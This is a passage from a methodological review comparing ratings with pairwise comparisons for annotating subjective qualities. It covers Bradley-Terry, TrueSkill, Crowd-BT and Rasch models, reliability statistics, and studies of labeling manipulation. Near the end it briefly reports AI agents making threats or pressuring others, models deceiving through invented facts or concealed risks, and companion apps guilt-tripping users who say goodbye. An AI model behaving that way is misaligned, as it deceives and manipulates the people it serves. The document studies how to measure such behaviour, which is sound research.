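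Microsoft sets $\beta$ to half the starting $\sigma$. With that setting, the winner of a comparison between two new items moves to a mean of 29.2 and the loser to 20.8, and both standard deviations fall from 8.3 to 7.2. If a new item instead beats an established one with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 2, the new item gains 5.3 points and the established one loses 0.3. Elo would move both by the same amount.

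Herbrich and colleagues compared the systems on thousands of matches from a test version of the game *Halo 2*. In one-on-one games, Elo predicted the wrong winner 33.2% of the time and TrueSkill 32.4%. The gap was much wider on close games. Elo was wrong on 40.6% of the games that were most evenly matched by TrueSkill's ratings, while TrueSkill was wrong on 30.8% of the games that were most evenly matched by Elo's.

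TrueSkill still depends on order, because it processes results one by one and simplifies the posterior after each. If C beats B and then B beats C, B ends with a mean of 26.5 and C with 23.5, although each has won once. The standard deviations are about 6, so readers can at least see that the gap is small relative to the uncertainty. When all the judgments have already been collected, a model that fits them together is the better choice.

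### Choosing the next pair

Scores that update after each answer can help a project choose which pairs to compare next. If C almost certainly beats A, asking another annotator about that pair adds little information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison with 50–50 odds gives about five times as much information about the gap between two items as one with 95–5 odds. Herbrich and colleagues point out that the fairest matches are also the most informative. There is also little to gain from comparing two items whose scores are already precise.

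*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) compared websites built by ten AI tools. Its system gave priority to pairs with uncertain ratings and close scores, and spread the comparisons across tools. After 4,075 judgments by design professionals, the top tool had a TrueSkill rating of 30.1, with a 95% interval from 26.6 to 33.6. The runner-up had 27.5, with an interval from 24.1 to 30.8. These intervals overlap, so the order of the top two is uncertain, which a table of Elo ratings wouldn't have shown.

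Haak and Schaer tested pair selection in simulations with 1,000 imaginary texts. Matching texts with similar scores gave better results than random matching in every setup. Replacing the final Elo scores with a Bradley-Terry fit to the same comparisons also improved the results in every setup. A project can therefore use Elo to choose pairs as it goes and a Bradley-Terry model to calculate the scores at the end.

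Of the methods that performed well in the simulations, ranking lists of ten texts took the least effort. Three rounds of lists reached a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true order, while 24 rounds of pairs reached 0.92 and took eight times the effort. This assumes that ranking ten texts takes only as much effort as five comparisons, which may be too optimistic for human annotators.

Simpson and Gurevych also simulated a project that starts with two labeled pairs and repeatedly adds labels for the two pairs with the most uncertain predictions. Their method reached 70% accuracy with 100 labels, while the support vector machine and the neural network hadn't reached it after 400. All three methods selected pairs this way, so the result shows that their method's uncertainty estimates were more useful, but it doesn't show that selecting uncertain pairs works better than random selection. This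 strategy can also leave mistakes uncorrected, because a pair with a confident but wrong prediction won't be chosen for labeling.

Selecting close pairs also makes annotators look less reliable, because they disagree more often on pairs that are hard to judge. Agreement figures from projects that select close pairs are therefore not comparable with figures from projects that use random pairs.

### Careless annotators and dissenting ones

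The basic models give every annotator equal influence. Chen and colleagues changed this in Crowd-BT, which estimates each annotator's reliability together with the item scores. If $p_{ij}$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that item $i$ beats item $j$, annotator $k$ picks $i$ with probability

$$\eta_k\,p_{ij} + (1-\eta_k)(1-p_{ij}).$$

An $\eta_k$ of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If someone guesses at random, $\eta_k$ is 0.5 and the expression equals 0.5 whatever the items' scores, so that person's answers don't affect the estimated scores. If someone has misread the instructions and always picks the less manipulative reply, $\eta_k$ is 0 and the model reverses their answers.

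Crowd-BT needs no prior information about which annotators are reliable. It estimates the item scores, checks how well each annotator's answers fit them, adjusts the reliability estimates and repeats. In the earlier example, where half the annotators guessed and an 80% majority fell to 65%, Crowd-BT could identify the guessers and recover most of the lost distance between the item scores, provided each person had judged enough pairs.

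The likelihood doesn't change if we reverse every score and replace each $\eta_k$ with $1-\eta_k$, so we can't tell from the data alone whether most annotators are right or most are wrong. Chen and colleagues start by assuming that everyone is reliable, and suggest using some questions with known answers if that assumption seems doubtful.

The system also chooses which annotator to ask. Sometimes it asks about a pair whose order is nearly certain, to test the annotator, and sometimes about an uncertain pair. It reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the full labeling cost.

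For a quality like manipulativeness, though, an unusual answer may reflect a different view rather than carelessness. If most annotators think guilt trips are more manipulative than flattery, but a few consistently think the opposite, Crowd-BT would mark those few as unreliable and might reverse their answers.

Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, extended their Gaussian process method to allow for such differences. Item $a$ has the following intensity for annotator $j$:

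$$f(a, j) = t(a) + \sum_{c} v_c(a)\,w_c(j).$$

The consensus score $t(a)$ is the same for all annotators. Each $v_c$ is a pattern of opinion, such as finding flattery especially manipulative, and $w_c(j)$ is how strongly annotator $j$ shares it.

On the noisy debate data, the extended model predicted the consensus about new arguments with 79% accuracy, compared with 77% for their earlier method, which treats all annotators as one person. A version that estimated scores with Crowd-BT and then predicted them from the text was 75% accurate. Estimating annotators' reliability didn't help here, perhaps because there were only about 11 training comparisons per annotator. The extended model also predicted individual annotators' choices best, but only slightly, with 72% accuracy against 71% and 69% for the other two.

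The Bayesian Mallows model describes differences between annotators through whole rankings. It assumes that each annotator has a complete ranking in mind, and that rankings further from the group's consensus are less common. Sørensen, Crispino and colleagues (2019), in *BayesMallows*, give the probability of a ranking $r$ of $n$ items as

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{Z_n(\alpha)}\exp\left[-\frac{\alpha}{n}\,d(r,\rho)\right],$$

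where $\rho$ is the consensus, $d$ is a measure of distance, $\alpha$ is how tightly annotators cluster around the consensus, and $Z_n(\alpha)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. One common distance counts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. With three farewells and an $\alpha$ of 3, about 49% of annotators would hold the consensus ranking and 2% its exact reverse.

Annotators can also make mistakes when they report their views. In *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Non-Transitive Pair Comparison Data*, Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017) asked 46 listeners which of two synthetic sounds better evoked human movement. Each listener judged 30 of the 66 possible pairs, and 37 listeners contradicted themselves at least once. Their model treats such contradictions as slips and estimates each listener's underlying ranking and the consensus ranking. It can also sort annotators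 into groups with different consensus rankings.

The basic version estimates one error rate for all annotators, so unlike Crowd-BT it doesn't separate careful annotators from careless ones. It also produces rankings rather than intensities, so it can't show how far apart two neighboring items are.

### A model for ratings

Ratings can have an equally careful model. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre developed in the late 1980s, extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch to tasks with human judges. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes each rater as an "independent expert" with their own severity, rather than a "scoring machine". If annotator $j$ answers question $q$ about item $i$, the model is

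$$\log\frac{P(\text{rating } k)}{P(\text{rating } k-1)} = \lambda_i - \delta_q - s_j - \tau_k.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the item's latent intensity, and $\delta_q$ is how hard it is to get a high answer to the question. The annotator's severity $s_j$ is higher for stricter people. The threshold $\tau_k$ is how much harder it is to get rating $k$ than the rating below it. The model does not assume that the steps between ratings are equal, which is the main assumption behind averaging raw scores.

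Suppose annotators rate emotional pressure as 0 (none), 1 (some) or 2 (strong). There is only one question, so we can drop $\delta_q$. Let the thresholds be −1 and 1, and let farewells B and C have intensities of 0 and 1. A strict annotator has a severity of 1 and a lenient one a severity of −1. The model predicts these average ratings:

| | Farewell B | Farewell C |
|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 0.60 | 1.00 |
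| Lenient annotator | 1.40 | 1.71 |

If the strict annotator rates only C and the lenient one only B, B has the higher raw average, 1.40 to 1.00, the same reversal as in the earlier example of a strict and a lenient annotator. The Rasch model can correct this, but only if shared items link the annotators. Without such links, adding 1 to both the strict annotator's severity and the intensity of every item that person rated would leave every predicted rating unchanged. The links can be indirect, as they can in a set of comparisons.

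Under the Rasch model, two yes-or-no ratings from the same annotator also work like a comparison when they differ. Suppose an annotator rates whether each farewell exerts pressure and says yes to exactly one of B and C. The odds that it was C are $e^{\lambda_C - \lambda_B}$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The annotator's severity cancels out, just as it does in a direct comparison.

Both models can also produce infinite maximum-likelihood intensities, either for a reply that everyone gives the highest possible rating or for an item that wins every comparison. A normal prior on the intensities keeps these estimates finite, and a prior on the severities makes extreme estimates less likely for someone who has rated only a few items.

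So a fair test of the two formats uses a statistical model for both. If a study fits a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons but only averages the ratings, part of any advantage it finds for comparisons may come from the analysis.

The Rasch model shifts each annotator's ratings up or down but gives everyone the same thresholds, so it can't fully describe someone who avoids both ends of the scale. It also assumes that each annotator is equally severe on all items, which is wrong for someone who is strict about guilt trips and lenient about flattery. More elaborate models give each annotator separate thresholds, but they need more ratings per person.

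### Measuring hate speech

*Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) applied the many-facet model to 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The scale ran from supportive remarks about a group to calls for genocide. About 10,000 crowd workers answered ten questions about the comments, including whether a comment was disrespectful, insulting or dehumanizing and whether it called for violence.

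Only four people rated each ordinary comment, so Kennedy and colleagues planned the overlap between workers. Every worker rated 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a small reference set that covered the whole scale, so each reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. They then checked that all the workers and comments formed a single network, with no two more than six links apart.

They fitted the model four times, removing more low-quality annotators and merging some answer options along the way. The final reliability was 0.94 for both the comments' scores and the annotators' severities. The figure for the comments' scores may be somewhat too high, because the model treats one person's ten answers about a comment as independent evidence. Someone who finds a comment insulting may carry that impression over to the other questions.

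The order of the questions gives some evidence of validity. The question about negative sentiment required the least hateful content for a high answer, and the question about genocide required the most, as Kennedy and colleagues had expected. The average scores of the reference comments also rose with their planned severity. But hostile comments scored close to dehumanizing ones, and violent comments close to genocidal ones, so they suggested merging the levels in each pair.

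They also argue that annotators don't need to agree. A strict person and a lenient person should give the same comment different ratings, and the model can use both people's ratings if each person is consistent. By this reasoning, a low kappa alone doesn't show that a set of ratings is bad. However, their study can't show whether ratings are better or worse than comparisons, because the workers gave only ratings.

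### Rating the emotional skills of language models

Elo remains popular for evaluating emotional qualities. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it to compare how nine models from 2025 handled emotional conversations in Chinese and English. They gave each model ratings for five qualities, such as empathetic understanding and natural expression. They chose Elo over Likert scales to reduce inconsistency within each judge and "judge drift", a gradual change in a judge's standards.

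In Chinese, ByteDance's Doubao came first with an overall rating of 1252, followed by Kimi K2 with 1214. OpenAI's GPT-5 came last with 825, although it was among the best at recognizing emotions in the study's objective tests. Lv and colleagues observed that GPT-5 tended to validate the user's feelings briefly and then offer a list of solutions.

The overall ratings fit some of the results better than others. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5 should beat Kimi K2 about 10% of the time and Doubao about 8%. Excluding draws, it won 12% of its comparisons with Kimi K2 but 35% of those with Doubao. A single scale may not capture how these models differ, or the ratings may depend on how Lv and colleagues combined the results. The published ratings don't include uncertainty estimates, which makes it harder to tell why the fit varies.

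Comparisons help with drifting standards, since a judge who becomes stricter is stricter with both responses. But Elo gives later judgments more weight, so it is a poor choice if judges' ideas of empathy change over time. A Bradley-Terry fit would weight all judgments equally. Ratings could also handle drift if a Rasch model gave each judge a separate severity for each session and some responses appeared in several sessions.

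## Experiments in which people labeled the same items both ways

Good statistical models exist for both formats, so the choice between them depends largely on how people answer each kind of question. Several research teams have tested this by collecting ratings and comparisons of the same items. None of the experiments below measured manipulativeness, but most measured qualities that also depend on judgment, such as emotional tone, beauty and helpfulness.

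### Positive and negative words

Kiritchenko and Mohammad scored 3,207 English terms for how positive or negative they were. About half were single words and the rest were short phrases. Twenty crowd workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms. Each format took about 64,000 answers, and workers in both had to pass the same kind of accuracy check.

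| Terms | Split-half reliability, best-worst | Split-half reliability, ratings | Rank correlation between the two formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 terms | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Phrases with a negating word | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Positive phrases with a negating word, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 | −0.05 |

Best-worst scaling was more reliable than ratings overall, and it matched their reliability of 0.95 with 30% as many answers. The difference in reliability was much larger for phrases with a negating word.

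Counting answers overstates how much time best-worst scaling saves, though, because each answer requires reading four terms and making two choices. *A Comparison of Emotion Annotation Approaches for Text* (Wood et al., 2018) used time stamps from this experiment and found that a best-worst answer took about twice as long as a rating. At that rate, collecting 30% as many answers would still take only about 60% as much time. For tweets, which take longer to read, the paper estimated that a best-worst answer takes 3 to 3.5 times as long as a rating on a five-point scale, so 30% as many answers would take about as long as the full set of ratings.

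A less obvious problem is that the reliability figures can overstate how reliable the comparisons are. Kiritchenko and Mohammad divided the workers' answers into two halves, but both halves covered the same sets of four terms. A term that happened to appear mostly with very negative terms would score too high in both halves, and this shared error would raise the measured reliability. Ratings don't have this problem, because workers rate each term on its own.

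The effect can be large. Suppose the terms are spread evenly along the scale, each appears in eight random sets, and annotators never disagree. The two halves would match perfectly, but scores from a new random grouping of the terms would correlate with the old ones at only about 0.9.

Such luck matters most among terms that are close together, and it may explain the odd last row of the table. If both formats measured the same thing, reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.17 would imply a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores, but the actual correlation was roughly zero. Alternatively, people may interpret a phrase like "nothing wrong" differently when they see it beside other terms.

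The average ratings also did well on a stricter test, correlating at 0.94 and 0.96 with those from two earlier rating studies on the overlapping terms. Best-worst scaling may still be more reliable, but this experiment can't show by how much. A fairer test would give the two halves of the annotators different sets.

### Chinese paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. The paintings were split into three categories, including landscapes, with 50 paintings and five experts per category. Each expert first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including brush technique, composition and artistic conception. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

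The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

However, each expert rated each painting only once on each quality, while each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons. Combining 24 answers cancels out many mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a second test that didn't combine answers. For each of the 612 pairs, they used each expert's ratings to infer which painting the expert considered better, then measured agreement between experts. Fleiss' kappa was 0.306 for the inferred comparisons and 0.373 for the real ones, so experts still agreed more when they compared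 paintings directly.

Part of that lead may come from the rating scale having only five points. Individual experts gave a 1 or a 5 to between 10% and 81% of the paintings. Someone who does this for 81% of paintings will rate both paintings the same in at least a third of pairs, even if they would prefer one when looking at the two together.

The order of the tasks may also have helped the comparisons, since the experts had seen every painting before they compared any. But the experts had help with rating that most projects don't provide, since they could at any time look at reference paintings that illustrated each score.

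The two methods differed most in expert time, with the comparisons taking about 108 hours and the ratings about 7. On average, two experts' rankings correlated at 0.739 when they came from comparisons and 0.621 when they came from ratings. By the standard formula for the reliability of averaged judgments, ratings from nine experts per category would be about as reliable as comparisons from five, and would have taken about 13 hours.

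Zhao and colleagues could probably have saved time by collecting fewer comparisons. When they tested smaller samples of pairs, using a model's judgments in place of the experts', the ranking nearly stopped changing well before 612 pairs. They then combined the two formats by using ratings to set the scale.

### Political ads and tweets

Carlson and Montgomery (2017) tested pairwise comparison on political advertising, a subject closer to manipulation than brushwork is. In *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*, online workers compared political texts, and a statistical model turned their answers into scores. The texts were ads for US Senate candidates and State Department reports about human rights. A dataset from this work, *cm comparisons*, contains 9,528 judgments of which of two ads was more negative.

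Carlson and Montgomery wanted to show that non-experts' comparisons can produce meaningful measures of political concepts. Their results are useful to anyone who plans to have crowd workers label persuasive messages, but comparisons can work without working better than ratings of the same ads.

*Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) compared pairwise comparisons with majority votes. A majority vote gives the same label to a message that six out of ten people call manipulative and one that all ten do. Averaged ratings would usually separate the two, so the result is a better argument against majority votes than against ratings.

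The clearest contrary result comes from Wood and colleagues, who collected both ratings and comparisons for 2,019 tweets. Crowd workers judged four aspects of the emotion in each tweet: valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how energetic), dominance (how much in control the person feels) and surprise. They rated single tweets on a five-point scale and compared pairs of tweets, with "about the same" as a third option. Workers agreed with each other more on ratings than on comparisons for valence and arousal, but less for dominance and surprise.

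Wood and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which required them to decide how much weight to give each kind of disagreement. They counted a disagreement as 1 if two workers picked different tweets, and as 0.2 if one picked a tweet and the other answered "about the same". They didn't test whether these values made the two formats comparable, and different values could have changed the result.

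But they also converted the ratings into implied comparisons, as Zhao and colleagues did, and scored these the same way as the real comparisons. Overall agreement was still higher for the implied comparisons, the opposite of the result with the paintings.

Wood and colleagues suggest that judging two texts at once may be harder than judging one. If so, the difficulty would be greater for long conversations, since an annotator has to remember the first while reading the second. It might be smaller for paintings, which people can look at side by side.

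In both experiments, comparisons did relatively well on the qualities that were hardest to define. For the paintings, their advantage over ratings was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, and smallest for coloration. For the tweets, they did best on dominance and surprise. This is a modest reason to expect comparisons to help with a vague quality like manipulativeness, although neither experiment was designed to test whether vagueness explains the pattern.

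### Why agreement figures are hard to compare

Correcting for chance isn't enough to make agreement figures from the two formats comparable, because annotators also disagree more often when the items in a pair are close on the quality being labeled.

We can use the Bradley-Terry model to calculate how strong this effect is. If each annotator picks the more intense item with probability $p$, two annotators agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If the more intense item appears equally often in each position, kappa is $(2p-1)^2$.

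| Chance of picking the more intense item | Two annotators agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 56% | 0.11 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 91% | 0.81 |

The annotators are equally careful in all three rows. Only the distance between the items differs.

Agreement on ratings also depends on the items. If annotators' errors vary as much as the items' true intensities do, two annotators' ratings will correlate at 0.5. If the items' true intensities were twice as spread out, the same annotators' ratings would correlate at 0.8.

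In a small experiment from *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people compared how well captions described images. The average kappa between two people was 0.85 when the two captions belonged to different images and 0.78 when they belonged to the same image. Minni and colleagues attribute the drop to captions that were closer in quality. In an existing dataset that scored the captions from 1 to 5, the scores in each pair differed by an average of 2.57 points for different images and 1.16 for the same image.

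The same people also rated ten captions. Minni and colleagues converted these ratings into implied comparisons, left out the ties, and found a kappa of 0.69. They concluded that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. But the ten rated captions differed by only 1.39 points on average, so it isn't fair to compare 0.69 with 0.85.

The same-image pairs are a better match, and comparisons still did better on those. But choosing between two captions of one image may be easier than judging captions of different images. Each task also had only ten questions, so one unusual person could noticeably change the results. In the comparisons between different images, seven of the eight people gave identical answers to every question, and the eighth differed on two.

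Researchers can also raise agreement by filtering the answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons of chatbot responses. Three to five annotators judged most pairs and said whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie. Before filtering, agreement was 0.489 on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

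Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart. This raised kappa to 0.843. They also removed pairs where the average preference rounded to zero, which raised it to 0.878.

Filtering like this can improve training data by removing careless answers and unclear cases. But Wang and colleagues chose the answers behind the final figure partly because the answers agreed with each other, so the 0.489 is a better guide to how often a new project's annotators will agree.

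The fairest way to compare the two formats is to convert ratings into implied comparisons and measure agreement on the same pairs in both, as Zhao and colleagues did. Researchers must then decide how to handle tied ratings. Excluding ties favors ratings because it removes many of the hardest pairs, while including them can favor comparisons because a coarse scale forces people to give equal ratings to items they could have told apart.

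### Whether the two formats pick the same winner

High agreement within each format doesn't guarantee that the formats agree with each other. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether they do, using responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. Crowd workers compared 500 pairs of responses, and other workers rated the same 1,000 responses from 1 to 7. Bansal and colleagues combined three people's answers in each format and checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the comparison.

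In one paper, ratings and comparisons disagreed in about 60% of cases, but the detailed results show that they did not usually pick opposite winners.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format but not in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involved a tie in only one of the two formats. Ties were common in the ratings, partly because about 80% of the responses scored above 4, which left few points on the scale to separate them.

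Still, when both formats produced a winner, the winners were different about a third of the time. If the two sets of answers had been unrelated, they would have matched in about 33% of pairs, which isn't far below the observed 40.6%.

It is less clear that the formats caused the disagreement. Thirteen people gave the ratings and 13 others made the comparisons, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one person's comparisons matched the combined comparisons of three others. They gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. If we score the ratings against the comparisons in the same way, agreement is 63.1%.

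Labels from the two formats differed about as much as labels from different people using the same format. The figures aren't directly comparable, because 62.7% is one person's agreement with a group of three, while 63.1% is the agreement between two groups of three. Two groups of three using the same format would probably agree somewhat more than 62.7% of the time, and the difference between that figure and 63.1% would be a better estimate of the format's effect.

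Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. Annotators saw two responses together and rated both from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 comparisons, these ratings put the responses in a different order than the separate ratings did. The disagreement could come from seeing the responses together or from ordinary inconsistency, but not from the difference between giving a number and picking a winner, since annotators used the same numbered scale both times.

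Bansal and colleagues think annotators pay attention to different qualities in each format. In their summary, people give denser responses higher ratings but choose more accurate responses in comparisons. In one of their detailed cases, however, people chose the denser response in the comparison and marked it down in the ratings.

Wang and colleagues had each annotator rate two responses for helpfulness and other qualities on a five-point scale, then say which was better and by how much. These preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. The two formats agreed far more closely than in the previous experiment, but annotators may have wanted their comparisons to match the ratings they had just given.

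When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons can pick up differences that a five-point scale misses. That is plausible, since two responses can both deserve a 3 while one is slightly better.

However, the filtering could produce many of these preferences by chance. If five annotators see no difference and flip a coin to decide which response to call "slightly better", at least three will always agree, so keeping the three most similar answers will always show a unanimous preference. With four annotators, this happens 62.5% of the time, and with three, 25%. The 45.5% is therefore weak evidence unless a second group of annotators prefers the same responses.

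### Effects on trained models

Developers often use human labels to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge a response and guides a chatbot's training. Wang and colleagues compared the two formats by training reward models on ratings and on comparisons of the same responses. They then measured how often each model picked the better response on RewardBench, a benchmark with 2,985 tasks.

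| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, without strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The two formats worked about equally well, and using both was slightly better. The comparisons matched the ratings only when they included the strength of each preference. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also tried to save work by inferring comparisons from the ratings, but the inferred comparisons trained weaker models than real ones did.

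Bansal and colleagues found that the format used to evaluate a model can affect which training labels look best. They trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. People then judged the chosen responses against those of an OpenAI model.

When people evaluated the outputs by comparing them, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people evaluated the outputs by rating them, training on comparisons had no advantage, with an increase of 4.3 points compared with 5 for training on ratings. A developer who trains and evaluates with the same format could therefore overestimate how much that format helps.

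### How adaptive pairing inflated reliability

Some of the highest reliability figures for comparisons come from education, where teachers and examiners compare students' essays instead of marking them, a method called comparative judgment. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (2012), Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97.

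Their system was adaptive, meaning it used earlier results to choose which essays to compare next. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) describes this as a popular way to select pairs. Concentrating on close pairs makes sense because they provide the most information.

The usual measure of reliability in this field is scale separation reliability, which Verhavert, in *Scale Separation Reliability*, traces to Rasch modeling. It estimates how much of the spread in the scores reflects real differences and how much is error:

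$$\text{SSR} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared standard error}}{\text{variance of the estimated scores}}.$$

If the scores have a variance of 4 and an average squared standard error of 1, the reliability is 0.75. Unlike split-half reliability, this figure can be calculated from one set of scores. It relies on the standard errors estimated by the model, so anything that artificially spreads the scores out will make them look more reliable.

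Bramley (2015), in *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, showed with simulations that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability statistic. Even random data could produce values above 0.8.

As a simplified example, suppose 100 essays are equally good and judges choose between them by flipping a coin. The first round of 50 comparisons produces 50 winners and 50 losers. The system treats the winners as better, so from then on it compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers.

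The first round is now the only evidence about the gap between the two groups, and the winners won all 50 of its comparisons. The estimated gap is therefore large, and no later result can correct it. If the system had kept choosing pairs at random, winners would have been compared with losers again and lost about half the time, and the estimated gap would have shrunk toward zero.

Real systems don't usually separate essays this strictly, but they can still have a milder version of the problem. An essay that gets lucky early will face high-scoring opponents, some of which were lucky too. It can then lose half its comparisons and keep its high score.

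The ranking of the geography essays may still be right, but the 0.97 can't be used to show that it is. Projects don't need to avoid adaptive pairing, which improved accuracy in Haak and Schaer's simulations. Those simulations compared the final scores with a known true order instead of relying on the model's estimate of its own errors.

Projects that label real conversations don't have a known true order, but they can have two separate groups of annotators score the same items, with each group's answers determining only which pairs that group compares. The correlation between the two sets of scores is a fair measure of reliability. Splitting the answers from a single run isn't enough. In the coin-flipping example, both halves would put the first-round winners above the losers, so the scores would look reproducible even though every essay was equally good.

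## What annotation records for manipulation, persuasion and flattery show

Several research teams have labeled manipulation, persuasion and flattery directly, with agreement ranging from barely better than chance to almost perfect. These figures can't establish whether ratings or comparisons work better, because the teams also chose different texts, annotators and statistics, and no published study appears to have had people both rate and compare the same items for manipulativeness. They do show how each format performs when people label these qualities.

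### Yes/no questions about manipulation

In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), Khanna, Seth and colleagues collected 220 conversations from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants often manipulate each other to win. Five students read each conversation and said whether it contained any mental manipulation. If they said yes, they chose from 11 techniques, such as intimidation, denial and playing the victim. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.429.

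Khanna and colleagues calculated that figure over 12 labels, the 11 techniques plus "non-manipulative", so two students who both saw manipulation but named different techniques could count as disagreeing.

The final label for each conversation was the one the students had chosen most often. On average, 3.0 of the five students had chosen the final label when it was "non-manipulative", 2.8 when it was a display of anger and only 1.8 when it was accusation, so a conversation could be labeled accusation even though most students hadn't called it that. The students also sometimes confused intimidation with rationalization, since a veiled threat can look like a reason.

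In *Inter-Agent Influence*, crowd workers answered yes/no questions about conversations between AI agents. Pairs of annotators matched on 68% of answers overall (kappa 0.27), but agreement depended heavily on the question. They matched 77% of the time on whether an agent had made a threat (kappa 0.39), but only 58% of the time on whether it had pushed beyond a neutral presentation of the facts (kappa 0.17). These figures are rough because only 53 conversations had two annotators. Still, it makes sense that people would agree more about threats, which an agent usually has to state, than about where presentation ends and advocacy begins.

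In a second task, the same workers decided whether an automatic scorer had correctly labeled the passages it flagged, for example with "liking" for flattery. They agreed with each other on 76% of these decisions, more than in the first task, but kappa fell to 0.14.

### How kappa can fall when agreement rises

Kappa fell because the workers accepted most of the labels, which made chance matches more common.

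| Task | Share of "yes" or "correct" answers | Matches expected by chance | Actual matches | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes/no questions | 33% | 56% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Checking labels | about 83% | 72% | 76% | 0.14 |
| Checking labels, if half were wrong | 50% | 50% | 76% | 0.52 |

The last row is hypothetical. (Across all the conversations, workers accepted 81% of the labels. The 83% is the rate that the published kappa implies for the conversations with two annotators.)

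The 0.14 still reflects real disagreement about which labels to reject. If both workers reject labels at the same rate, these figures imply that when one worker rejected a label, the other also rejected it only about 28% of the time, compared with 17% for a random label. The workers agreed mostly on labels they both accepted, and gave little consistent evidence about which labels were wrong.

Kappa can also change with the share of manipulative texts, even when the annotators are equally accurate. Suppose two annotators each flag 80% of manipulative conversations and 10% of harmless ones, making their mistakes independently. If half the conversations are manipulative, as in the *Survivor* dataset, they agree 75% of the time and kappa is 0.49. If only 5% are manipulative, they agree 81% of the time and kappa is 0.20. A team labeling ordinary chats, where manipulation is rarer, should expect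 a lower kappa than one labeling a balanced collection.

Kappa is undefined when all annotators give every item the same label. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), three language models checked texts for several persuasive strategies, and none of them found a case of "negative fabrication". They agreed completely, but the agreement expected by chance was also 100%, so the formula for kappa divides zero by zero.

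Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement in *Inter-Agent Influence*. The research team read 48 cases in which workers had disagreed with the automatic scorer. Twelve were clear mistakes by the scorer, and nearly all the others came from ambiguity in the labeling rules. The rules for "manipulation", for instance, gave examples that were broader than the definition. The scorer tended to follow the examples, and the workers the definition. Better instructions might have raised agreement without changing the format.

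Experts can agree much more closely. In *DECOR* (2026), two specialists in AI deception labeled 600 scenarios for three kinds of deception: inventing facts, concealing risks and being deliberately vague. Kappa was 0.870 for the model's reasoning and 0.836 for its responses. But it was 0.554 for responses about education, because the specialists found it hard to tell strategic vagueness from a teacher's simplification.

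### Emotional pressure as a category

De Freitas and colleagues labeled emotional pressure by category rather than rating its degree. Two of them read companion apps' replies to users' goodbyes, drew up six categories of manipulation and then sorted the replies independently. They reported agreement (alpha) of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the app, and analyzed only the replies on which they agreed. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, while the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, had none.

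The alpha of 1.00 was for Flourish. If both coders judged all of its replies non-manipulative, their labels did not vary, and a chance-corrected statistic would be undefined, like the kappa for negative fabrication. The figures for the other apps are more informative, but they come from two people who had developed the categories together using the same replies. New annotators working from written definitions would probably agree less.

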